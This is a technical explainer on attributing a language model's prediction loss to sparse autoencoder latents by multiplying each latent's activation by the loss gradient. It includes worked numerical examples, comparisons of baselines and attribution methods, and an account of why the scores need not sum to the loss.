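# Attributing a Model's Loss to Latent Features by Activation Times Gradient

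## Background: loss, latent features and gradients

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is a number computed for each prediction, and it is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, can rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of many simpler parts, called latents, and want to know which latents raise the loss and which lower it. They can get an answer with little compute by multiplying each latent's activation, or strength, by the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation.

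### The prediction loss

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The model in their figure gives probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The cross-entropy loss on this prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next:

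L = −ln p(actual next token)

If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 nats. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and base-two logarithms would give bits. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave the actual token, not on how it divided the rest among the wrong ones.

The loss is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to the correct token, and it has no upper limit. A table of logarithms in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025) illustrates the scale. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693, 0.1 gives 2.303 and 0.01 gives 4.605, so each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 nats. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Two tokens with probabilities 0.44 and 0.9 have a mean loss of (0.82 + 0.11)/2, or about 0.46 nats.

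In its last step, the model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raising one token's logit therefore lowers every other token's probability.

### The residual stream, and why neurons are hard to read

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every token position the model carries a vector of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the token's original embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the input) plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

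x after layer ℓ = embedding + sum of the attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ

Attention sublayers move information between token positions. MLP sublayers, which are small networks of neurons, work on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream through a linear projection and add their output back to it, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless another layer cancels it. The stream's vector at each position has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

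There is little reason to expect the individual coordinates of a residual stream vector to be meaningful on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would change the coordinates but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. The stream therefore has no privileged basis. (They set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer.) Individual neurons inside an MLP are more promising, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which distinguishes their axes from other directions.

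Even those neurons are usually polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several concepts with nothing obvious in common. The popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, add that superposition only helps if each feature is rarely active, because otherwise the overlapping directions interfere too often. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat superposition as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Whatever the cause, what follows assumes only that single coordinates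 make poor units and that other directions in the same space might make better ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns such directions from examples. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect its activation vectors at one place in the network, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few ingredients. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activations of the latents:

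a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. (Newer SAEs use other functions here.) The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by a fixed vector and adds up the results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the outcome as a decomposition of the model's activation, which in the notation used from here on reads:

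x = Σ a_i d_i + b + ε

Here a_i is the activation of latent i on this token, d_i is its decoder direction, b is a bias that is the same for every token, and ε is the reconstruction error. The sum of the first two terms is the reconstruction, x̂. The equation holds exactly for any SAE because ε is defined as whatever the reconstruction leaves out, though a worse SAE has a larger ε.

Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small open model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and gave each SAE 32,768 latents, 64 times the number of dimensions. Nearly all of these latents are zero on a typical token. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so ε carries information that the model uses.

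A latent is a coordinate that training happened to produce, and a feature is the concept that someone takes it to represent. The match between them can be loose. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active only on apostrophes, whereas the residual-stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes also represented other things. But the latent was not active on all apostrophes, and two more latents covered apostrophes in other contexts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that neurons are built into the architecture, while latents are learned by the interpreter and depend on the learning procedure, so an explanation in terms of latents is a hypothesis about the computation.

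### Two different losses

The SAE has a loss of its own, and it is easy to confuse with the one above. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the SAE's training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |a_i|

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the second penalises large activations and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that counts the nonzero latents instead of adding up their sizes. Neither formula contains the next token, and the SAE's loss is used only to train the SAE. L always means the language model's prediction loss, which is the loss to divide among the latents.

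Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random perturbations to activations and measured the change in prediction loss. The size of a perturbation was only weakly correlated with its effect, which could differ by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. A small SAE reconstruction error can therefore affect the prediction much more than a large one.

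He and colleagues saw something similar in SAEs for the Qwen3 models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the SAEs captured a substantial share of the variance at nearly every layer. But when they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, the share of predictive performance that survived in the residual stream dropped markedly around layers 2 to 4 and rose again in later layers.

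### The gradient with respect to a latent

To connect the loss L to the latents, we treat it as a function of the activation at one layer and one token position in a fixed text. L(x) is the loss when we replace that activation with any vector x and run the remaining layers. Attention carries information to later positions, so x can also affect the predictions at later tokens. L can be the loss on one prediction or the average over many, and the examples here use the loss on a single prediction.

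A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay put. The gradient ∇L(x) is the list of these derivatives, one for each coordinate of x. The chain rule then handles quantities that act on the loss through x. If latent i grows by a small amount h, x moves by h times d_i, and L changes by approximately h times the dot product of the gradient with d_i. (The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.) Letting h shrink to zero gives

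∂L/∂a_i = ∇L(x) · d_i

A made-up model is small enough to do this by hand. Its vocabulary holds two tokens, "all" and "the", and its activation x has two coordinates. The logit of "all" minus the logit of "the" is z = x_1 − 2x_2, and the token that actually comes next is "all". With two tokens, softmax reduces to p(all) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so L = ln(1 + e^(−z)). The SAE has two latents, a bias of zero and, on this token, no error:

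| | Activation a_i | Decoder direction d_i |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Latent 2 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Adding up the parts gives x = (2.6, 0.8) and z = 2.6 − 1.6 = 1. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313 nats. The derivative of L with respect to z is −(1 − p) = −0.269. Since z rises by 1 per unit of x_1 and falls by 2 per unit of x_2, the gradient at x is (−0.269, 0.538). Its dot products with d_1 and d_2 are −0.269 and 0.269, so a small increase in latent 1 would lower the loss, and a small increase in latent 2 would raise it at the same rate. This is because z equals a_1 − a_2, so latent 1 pushes the model towards "all" and latent 2 pushes it towards "the".

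The formula for ∂L/∂a_i holds the other latents and the error ε fixed. The natural way to compute the error in code is x − x̂, but if the program differentiates through that subtraction, any change in a_i changes x̂ and ε by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum stays at x, so the derivative is zero for every latent. Marks and colleagues describe this problem and avoid it with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat ε as a constant during differentiation.

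Holding the other latents fixed is also a choice. The derivative describes a hypothetical increase in one latent alone, but in a real run the activations tend to vary together because the encoder computes them all from the same x.

Computing all 32,768 derivatives for a Pythia SAE takes one backward pass and one matrix multiplication. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, starts at the loss and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. A single backward pass yields ∇L(x), and the work doesn't depend on the number of latents. Olmo and colleagues then multiply this gradient by the transposed decoder matrix, which takes the dot product with every d_i at once.

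### Ablation, and the question of shares

A derivative concerns small changes. To find out what happens without a latent altogether, researchers ablate it: they replace its activation by a baseline value and run the rest of the model again. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses zero as the baseline and records the change in some downstream measure. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) states the same operation for a whole set S of latents as a subtraction from the residual stream:

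x̃ = x − Σ a_i d_i, with the sum over the latents in S

The subtraction starts from the model's own x, so it removes only the chosen latents and keeps the reconstruction error. Latents can also be set to a baseline other than zero. When Marks and colleagues tested how much of a behaviour a set of latents could explain, they replaced everything outside the set with its average over the data (mean ablation). For a single latent with baseline a_i⁰, the subtracted term becomes (a_i − a_i⁰) d_i.

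Attributing a token's loss to latents means dividing one number among many of them. Ablating the latents one at a time seems a natural way to do this, but the resulting changes in loss need not add up to the change from ablating them together. In the made-up model, removing latent 1 takes z from 1 to −1 and raises the loss by 1.000, while removing latent 2 takes z from 1 to 2 and lowers the loss by 0.186. These changes sum to a rise of 0.814, but removing both latents takes z to 0 and the loss to 0.693, a rise of only 0.380.

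The numbers disagree because the effect of one latent depends on whether the other is present. Removing latent 2 lowers the loss only slightly when latent 1 is present, because the model already favours "all", but lowers it by 0.620 when latent 1 is absent. The effect of latent 2 therefore has at least two values, and the ablations give no basis for choosing one as its share. Ablating latents one at a time also takes a new forward pass for each. The loss contribution, a_i times ∂L/∂a_i, can instead be computed for every latent from the same backward pass. Whether it gives each latent a sensible share depends on what the product approximates.

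## The score and the Taylor expansion behind it

Multiplying a latent's activation by the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation estimates, with the sign reversed, how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero. The product is also the exact rate at which the loss changes as the activation is scaled up from its current value.

### Definition and sign

The loss contribution of latent i on one token is

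c_i = a_i ∂L/∂a_i = ∇L(x) · (a_i d_i)

The second form follows from ∂L/∂a_i = ∇L(x) · d_i and is the dot product of the gradient with the vector that the latent adds to the model's activation. Like the loss, it is measured in nats.

Activations from a ReLU encoder are never negative, so c_i takes its sign from the derivative. If c_i is negative, strengthening the latent slightly would lower the loss, so the latent is helping the model predict the correct next token. If c_i is positive, the latent is making that prediction worse. The score is zero when the latent is inactive or when a small change in its activation would not affect the loss.

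Papers differ on the sign. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, a study of how language models read temporarily ambiguous sentences, Hanna and Mueller (2024) use the same product but replace the loss with a difference between two next-token probabilities. Marks and colleagues measure the effect of an ablation as the output metric after the ablation minus the metric before it, which gives −c_i if the metric is the loss.

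### The effect of removing one latent

Taylor's theorem expresses the value of a smooth function at one point through its value and derivatives at another. Take L as a function of a_i alone, with the other latents and the reconstruction error fixed. Going from the actual activation to zero is a step of −a_i, so

L(a_i set to 0) = L − a_i ∂L/∂a_i + ½ a_i² ∂²L/∂a_i² − …

All the derivatives on the right are evaluated at the actual activation. The first-order term is −c_i, so if we drop the higher-order terms, removing the latent changes the loss by about −c_i.

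A variant of the made-up model shows how good the estimate is. The two latents keep their activations (2 and 1) and decoder directions, but the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the other is now x_1 − 1.375x_2. In terms of the latents, this margin is

m = a_1 − 0.5a_2 = 1.5

Latent 1 still pushes towards the correct token, and latent 2 pushes against it half as hard per unit. The model gives the correct token a probability p of 0.818, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.201 nats. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, again −(1 − p), is −0.182, and the rest follows:

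| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation a_i | 2 | 1 |
| Derivative ∂L/∂a_i | −0.182 | +0.091 |
| Loss contribution c_i | −0.365 | +0.091 |
| Change in loss on removal, first-order estimate | +0.365 | −0.091 |
| The same with the second-order term | +0.663 | −0.073 |
| Actual change in loss on removal | +0.773 | −0.074 |

The first-order estimates have the right signs and the right order of size, but the estimate for latent 1 is less than half the true effect. The model is already fairly confident at m = 1.5, so the loss is not very sensitive to the margin there. Removing latent 1 lowers the margin to −0.5 and steepens the slope of the loss with respect to a_1 from −0.182 to −0.622, but the first-order estimate uses the starting slope throughout.

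In this model, the estimate always understates the harm of removing a helpful latent and overstates the benefit of removing a harmful one. The loss is convex in the margin, and the margin is linear in each activation, so the tangent line used for the estimate lies below the loss curve everywhere except where they touch. In a real model, the layers after the SAE make the logits a nonlinear function of a_i, so the error can go in either direction.

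Taylor's theorem also gives the error, which equals ½ a_i² times the second derivative at some point between 0 and a_i. In the example, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which never exceeds ¼. Removing latent 1 moves the margin by 2, so the error is at most ½ × 4 × ¼ = 0.5 nats, and the actual error is 0.408. The estimate is most accurate for latents with small effects. Removing latent 2 moves the margin by only 0.5, so the error is at most 0.031 nats, and the actual error is 0.017.

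Adding the second-order term would make the estimate more accurate, as the table shows. The second derivative with respect to a_i is d_iᵀ H d_i, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of L with respect to x. Computing this derivative exactly takes a further pass through the network for each latent, and the same compute could be used to ablate the latent and measure the exact effect.

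Expanding around zero instead of the actual activation would not solve the problem either. The slope at a_1 = 0 is −0.622, so the estimate for latent 1 would be 1.245, which overshoots the exact effect by more than the usual estimate undershoots it. Finding that slope also requires running the model without latent 1, and that run already gives the exact effect.

### A multiplier on the latent

Put a multiplier α in front of the activation, so that the latent adds α a_i d_i to the model instead of a_i d_i. At α = 1 the model runs normally, and at α = 0 the latent is gone. By the chain rule,

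dL/dα at α = 1 = a_i ∂L/∂a_i = c_i

The score c_i is exactly the rate at which the loss changes with α at α = 1. Increasing the activation by 1% therefore changes the loss by c_i/100, up to a small error that vanishes as the percentage shrinks. In the example, raising a_1 from 2 to 2.02 lowers the loss by 0.0036 nats, which matches c_1/100 = −0.0036. The removal estimate extrapolates this rate from α = 1 to α = 0. It is exact if the loss is linear in a_i over that range, and otherwise it has the errors described above.

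The score c_1 = −0.365 is a rate of change in the loss at latent 1's current activation, so it does not establish that latent 1 lowers the model's loss by 0.365 nats.

The multiplier also explains why the product is a more natural quantity than either of its factors. The scale of a latent is partly a convention. Someone could double every decoder direction and halve every activation, and the SAE would produce exactly the same reconstructions. All the activations would be half as large and all the derivatives twice as large, but c_i would not change, because 1% of a latent is the same vector on either scale. (Marks and colleagues settle the scale by giving every decoder direction length 1.)

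### Baselines other than zero

Nothing in the derivation requires the latent to go to zero. For any baseline a_i⁰, the step is a_i⁰ − a_i, and the first-order expansion becomes

L(a_i set to a_i⁰) ≈ L − (a_i − a_i⁰) ∂L/∂a_i

The score relative to this baseline, a_i⁰, is the gradient times the difference between the activation and the baseline. When a_i⁰ = 0, the score is c_i.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose that latent 2 has an average activation of 1.5 over a large body of text. Its score is (1 − 1.5) × 0.091 = −0.046 relative to that average, but +0.091 relative to zero. Both scores are correct, because latent 2 makes the right answer less likely but is less active here than usual. The model therefore does better than it would at the average activation, and raising a_2 from 1 to 1.5 increases the loss by 0.051 nats.

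A mean baseline also gives nonzero scores to latents that are inactive on the token, because their activation of zero differs from their mean. With a zero baseline, every inactive latent scores zero, so only the few active ones need to be examined.

Hanna and Mueller defend setting SAE latents to zero. They consider this unprincipled for ordinary neurons, since zero need not be a typical value for a neuron. But they argue that an SAE's bias and its penalty on large activations leave a latent nonzero only when it makes part of x differ from its mean. This argument is persuasive for a latent that is active on one token in a thousand, since its average is close to zero, but less persuasive for a latent that is active on most tokens, since zero is then the unusual value.

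The baseline can also come from a second text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares each input with a corrupted version of it and scores the latents by the difference. Latents with the same activation on both inputs score zero, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 latents with a nonzero score on each example. With this baseline, the scores reflect only what differs between the two texts, so a latent that matters equally in both drops out.

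### OpenAI's formula

In December 2025, OpenAI published a version of the score that differs from c_i in three ways. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted to find the latents behind unwanted completions. They score the latents at each token of the prompt, and their L is the cross-entropy loss on the completion that follows. In the notation used here, with x̄ for the average activation vector over many prompts, their formula is

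δ_i = −(∇L(x) · d_i) × ((x − x̄) · d_i)

Because of the minus sign, δ_i estimates how much the loss would rise if the latent were ablated, so a positive δ_i marks a latent that supports the completion. The baseline is the mean rather than zero. For simplicity, Dupre la Tour and Mossing replace the activation a_i with x · d_i, the projection of the whole activation vector onto the decoder direction. This projection does not use the SAE's encoder.

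The derivation is otherwise the same. If d_i has length 1, replacing the projection of x onto d_i with that of x̄ moves x by −((x − x̄) · d_i) d_i, and the dot product of that movement with the gradient is δ_i. The SAE typically has two million latents, far too many to ablate one at a time.

The projection and the activation can be quite different numbers. Substituting the SAE's decomposition for x gives

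x · d_i = a_i + Σ a_j (d_j · d_i) + (b + ε) · d_i, with the sum over all other latents j

The projection thus includes whatever the other latents, the bias and the error contribute along the same direction. The two decoder directions in the example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have a dot product of 0.6. Latent 1 has an activation of 2 but a projection of 2.6, and latent 2 has an activation of 1 but a projection of 2.2. Setting x̄ to zero leaves only this difference and gives δ_1 = 0.474 and δ_2 = −0.201, compared with −c_1 = 0.365 and −c_2 = −0.091. Latent 2's score more than doubles in size because latent 1 contributes along its direction.

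The loss contribution estimates the effect of subtracting what latent i itself adds, while δ_i estimates the effect of resetting the whole component along d_i, including what other latents add. A latent can therefore be inactive according to the encoder and still have a large δ_i. The example's overlap of 0.6 exaggerates the gap for a typical pair, since random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions overlap much less, but SAEs can learn similar directions for related concepts. Subtracting x̄ removes the part of the overlap that is constant across prompts.

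Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ_i over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the score for a completion without the unwanted behaviour. They warn that the approximation is decent only if the gradient stays mostly constant between the actual projection and the baseline.

### Activation alone and gradient alone

Researchers often pick out latents by activation, looking at whichever are strongest on a text, or by gradient, looking at those to which the output is most sensitive. The product can disagree with both. Suppose that three latents are active on a token:

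| | Activation | Derivative ∂L/∂a_i | Loss contribution c_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 10 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Latent B | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Latent C | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

Ranking the latents by activation gives A, B, C. Ranking them by the size of the gradient gives C, B, A, and ranking them by the size of the loss contribution gives B, C, A. Latent A is strongly active, but the later layers hardly use it for this prediction. Latent C is barely active but would have a large effect if it were stronger. A fourth latent with an activation of zero and a derivative of −3 would rank first by gradient size, but removing it would change nothing.

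Dupre la Tour and Mossing conclude that the gradient is suited to finding latents that could produce a given completion if someone increased their activations. Activation times gradient is better for finding latents that did contribute to the completion, since those must also be active.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared activation times gradient with activation alone. They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model, with an SAE of 131,000 latents, and tested it on questions about short passages, using only questions the model answered correctly. They ranked the latents by the average of each score over the input, then set the top-ranked latents to zero on every token. They took the gradient of the model's output on its answer, not of the loss, and kept only latents with a positive influence.

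Removing the top latent by activation left 94.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 80.5% for the top latent by activation times gradient. When the top ten latents were removed, the figures were 91.8% and 51.2%, respectively. Only 18% of the top 51 or so latents by activation were also among the same number of top latents by activation times gradient.

Some of this advantage is built in, because the product uses the gradient of the answer whose survival the test measures, whereas the average activation contains no information about that answer. But a ranking meant to predict the effect of removing a latent should depend on what the latent affects. Shu and colleagues did not test the gradient alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from multiplying it by the activation.

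### Where the score comes from

The multiplier came first, in Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* in the late 1980s. They wanted to shrink neural networks by deleting units that did not matter, and defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training data for each unit. So they gave each unit a coefficient that scales its output, and estimated its relevance as minus the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient, evaluated at 1. This is −c_i, with a unit instead of a latent and their error instead of the loss.

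They already saw that the estimate could be rough. In one small network, only the first of four inputs was needed to get the answer right. Its measured relevance was 5.36 and its estimated relevance was 0.46, though both measures put it well ahead of the other three. The error function also mattered. In another network, one unit handled 15 of the 16 cases and a second handled the one exception. With an error that was linear in the distance from the target, their estimated relevances were 1.49 and 0.17. With the usual squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranks the two units in the wrong order. The derivative of the squared error goes to zero as the output approaches the target, and the network had learned the 15 ordinary cases best, so the first unit's estimate shrank more. Cross-entropy has the same weakness, since its derivative with respect to the margin in the example is −(1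 − p), which goes to zero as p, the probability of the right token, approaches 1.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived the same product from the Taylor expansion. They were removing feature maps, the outputs of individual filters, from image-recognition networks. One network had 4,224 maps, so testing each removal was too slow. They took the absolute value of the product because they wanted to delete maps whose removal would change the loss little in either direction.

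They dropped the second-order term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLU activations tend to make it small. ReLU activations don't remove the curvature of the loss function itself, though, which is the only curvature in the example above. In their implementation, Optimal Brain Damage, an older method that drops the first-order term and keeps the second-order one, took 30 times as long to compute as their score. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later pointed out that the first-order score is the same as SNIP, a criterion for pruning weights, with activations in place of the weights.

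Meanwhile, researchers were explaining networks' outputs by multiplying gradients by inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. They also show that layer-wise relevance propagation, whose rules do not obviously involve gradients, reduces to gradient times input when the activation functions are piecewise linear and the bias terms are included.

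But Shrikumar and colleagues were arguing for their own method, DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from reference activations through the network instead of gradients. In a small network of theirs, a ReLU is switched off, so both inputs have a gradient of zero and therefore a score of zero. Yet the output is 0.1, and it would be 0.5 if the inputs were at their reference value of 0.

Researchers then applied the score to transformers, at first to rank attention heads. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) puts a mask variable on each head, equivalent to Mozer and Smolensky's coefficient, and chooses which heads to remove based on the loss's average sensitivity to that variable. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) computes the importance of heads in a 66-billion-parameter model from the absolute value of activation times gradient. *Entropy Meets Importance*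 (2025) states explicitly that the derivative with respect to the mask equals the product of gradient and activation.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces the zero baseline with the activation from a second run of the model. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a single activation from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves towards the other answer. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all such replacements at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of roughly 30,000 when patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

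Nanda presents the technique as a way to find candidates to check with actual patching. It approximates the effect of replacing a small activation, such as the output of one head, better than that of replacing a whole residual stream vector. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of cases where it fails. Marks and colleagues applied it to SAE latents. They used the second run as the baseline when they had pairs of texts, and zero when they had only one text.

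## Whether the scores add up to the loss

The loss contributions of all the latents on a token add up to the rate at which the loss on that token changes as the latents' activations are all scaled up by the same factor. This rate generally does not equal the loss itself.

### What the sum measures

The multiplier α can also go in front of all the latents at once, leaving the SAE's bias and reconstruction error alone:

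x(α) = α Σ a_i d_i + b + ε

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss at α = 1 is

dL/dα = Σ a_i ∂L/∂a_i = Σ c_i

In the running example, the activations are a_1 = 2 and a_2 = 1, so the margin is m = a_1 − 0.5a_2 = 1.5. The scores are −0.365 and +0.091, which sum to −0.274. Strengthening both latents by 1% would therefore lower the loss by 0.0027 nats. The loss itself is 0.201 nats, so the sum differs from it in both size and sign.

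The sum of the scores cannot equal the loss in general. If we add 5 to L at every possible activation, the loss rises by 5 nats, but every derivative stays the same, and so does every score.

A constant like this cancels if the target is the difference between the loss and its value at a baseline. Scores that always sum to this difference satisfy completeness, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes as a full accounting of the change in a function's value. With both latents at zero, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693, so complete scores would sum to 0.201 − 0.693 = −0.492. The loss contributions sum to only 56% of that.

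The scores do not add up to the loss because, like the removal estimates, they use only the slope at the actual activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an extreme case: the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so activation times gradient is zero at x = 2.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove a more general version for functions made of linear pieces. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, but its gradient contains only the weights, so the gradient and the input are not enough to recover the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input adds no information about the constant, so activation times gradient has the same limitation.

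### When a sum is exact

If the loss were a linear function of the latents, its slope would be the same everywhere and the scores would sum exactly to the loss minus its value at zero. Euler's theorem covers a wider class. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if f(λx) = λᵏ f(x) for every positive λ. For such functions the theorem, which *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) applies to neural networks, gives

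Σ x_i ∂f/∂x_i = k f(x)

The proof is to differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to λ and set λ = 1. When k = 1, input times gradient sums exactly to the output.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the input scores sum to the output. This is because doubling the input to a ReLU or a matrix multiplication doubles its output, so the same holds for any stack of the two. The sum fails when the network has biases, but Srinivas and Fleuret restore it by treating each bias as an extra input, scored by the bias times its gradient. The scores of the inputs and biases then sum to the output. For activation functions other than ReLU, they take the tangent line at the current value and count its intercept as another bias. In networks with batch normalisation, they found that the implicit biases from that layer were often much larger than the ordinary ones, so the biases' share of the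 output can be substantial.

These results apply to logits but not to cross-entropy loss, which is not homogeneous of positive degree in the logits. Such a function must be zero when its inputs are zero, but when all the logits are zero, the model spreads its probability evenly and the loss is ln V, where V is the vocabulary size. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) builds image networks without biases to get exact sums. It counts the softmax as part of the loss and attributes a single logit.

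How far the sum then misses the loss can be worked out exactly. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives Euler's relation for a loss computed on top of a homogeneous function. Its version concerns a network's parameters, but the same differentiation works for activations. Suppose that the logits z_j are homogeneous of degree 1 in the latents, with no SAE bias or error. Then

Σ c_i = Σ z_j ∂L/∂z_j

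The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is p_j for a wrong token and p_j − 1 for the correct one, so the right-hand side is the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities, minus the logit of the correct token. The loss is ln Σ exp(z_j) minus the same correct logit. Subtracting one from the other leaves

L − Σ c_i = −Σ p_j ln p_j

which is the entropy of the model's output distribution, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. In the example, the probabilities 0.818 and 0.182 have an entropy of 0.475, and −0.274 + 0.475 = 0.201. So even in this idealised case the scores miss the loss by an amount that has nothing to do with which token came next. The gap is small only when the model is nearly certain, rightly or wrongly.

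### The bias and the error take shares too

The latents are only part of the activation. Taking the dot product of the gradient with each part of the SAE's decomposition gives

∇L(x) · x = Σ c_i + ∇L(x) · b + ∇L(x) · ε

The total on the left does not depend on the SAE. A different SAE divides the same total differently among its latents, its bias and its error. In the example, the bias and error are zero, so the latents' scores sum to the full −0.274. Suppose a worse SAE had learned latent 1 but not latent 2. The vector (0.6, 0.8) that latent 2 supplied would become the error, with a score of +0.091, and the sum over latents would change to −0.365 even though the language model is the same.

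Leaving out the error term can therefore make an SAE's latents look more helpful, or more harmful, than the activation they come from. Marks and colleagues keep the errors as separate components with their own estimated effects, and *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also gives the SAE error its own score. Including the error makes the attribution complete to first order, but the error's share is a single number for a vector that nobody has interpreted.

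### A total of zero before the final normalisation

Transformers normalise the residual stream before converting it to logits. One common version is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, point out that doubling the vector also doubles its root mean square, so the output stays the same. If x is the residual stream just before this layer, then L(αx) = L(x) for every positive α. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

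∇L(x) · x = 0

By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions of degree 0, the scores of the latents, the bias and the error at this point in the model sum to zero on every token, whether the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. The latents' scores alone therefore sum to the negative of the combined scores of the bias and the error.

The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling, and the argument works there too, since the mean doubles along with everything else. In practice both layers add a small constant κ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the result slightly inexact. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the exact relation for LayerNorm:

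total before the layer = κ/(κ + Var[x]) × total after it

where both totals are sums of activation times gradient, and the one after the layer uses the standardised vector. If κ is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, about one part in 100,000 of the total survives.

Inserting an RMSNorm between x and the margin in the running example divides x by its root mean square, which is 1.924 for x = (2.6, 0.8). The margin falls from 1.5 to 0.780, and the loss rises to 0.377 nats. The scores are now −0.155 for latent 1 and +0.155 for latent 2. They cancel because increasing both latents by 1% only makes x longer, and the normalisation undoes that. The two latents still don't matter equally, since removing latent 1 raises the loss by 0.731, while removing latent 2 lowers it by 0.160.

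At earlier layers the total is usually not zero. In most current transformers, each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so it ignores the stream's length, but it adds its output to the original. Doubling x therefore doubles one part of the sum and not the other, which changes the direction of the stream that reaches the final normalisation. If only one sublayer remains, with output u, the final stream is x + u. Let G be the gradient with respect to that final stream. The zero total applies there, so G · (x + u) = 0. Stretching x leaves u unchanged, which gives

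∇L(x) · x = G · x = −G · u

The total one sublayer before the end equals the negative of the share of that sublayer's output. No formula this simple holds with more sublayers, because changing the stream's direction changes what the later sublayers add.

The zero also disappears when researchers hold the normalisation factor fixed. They often do this because it makes the layer linear, so that each part of the stream has a separate effect on the output. In the example, fixing the factor at 1.924 gives scores of −0.327 and +0.082, which sum to −0.245. Ali and colleagues fix the factor with a stop-gradient on the denominator of every LayerNorm. They also treat the attention weights as constants, because those weights depend on the activations too and generally prevent the total from being conserved. With both changes, activation times gradient conserves its total through these layers, and in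 their tests it explained transformers' outputs better than the unmodified product did.

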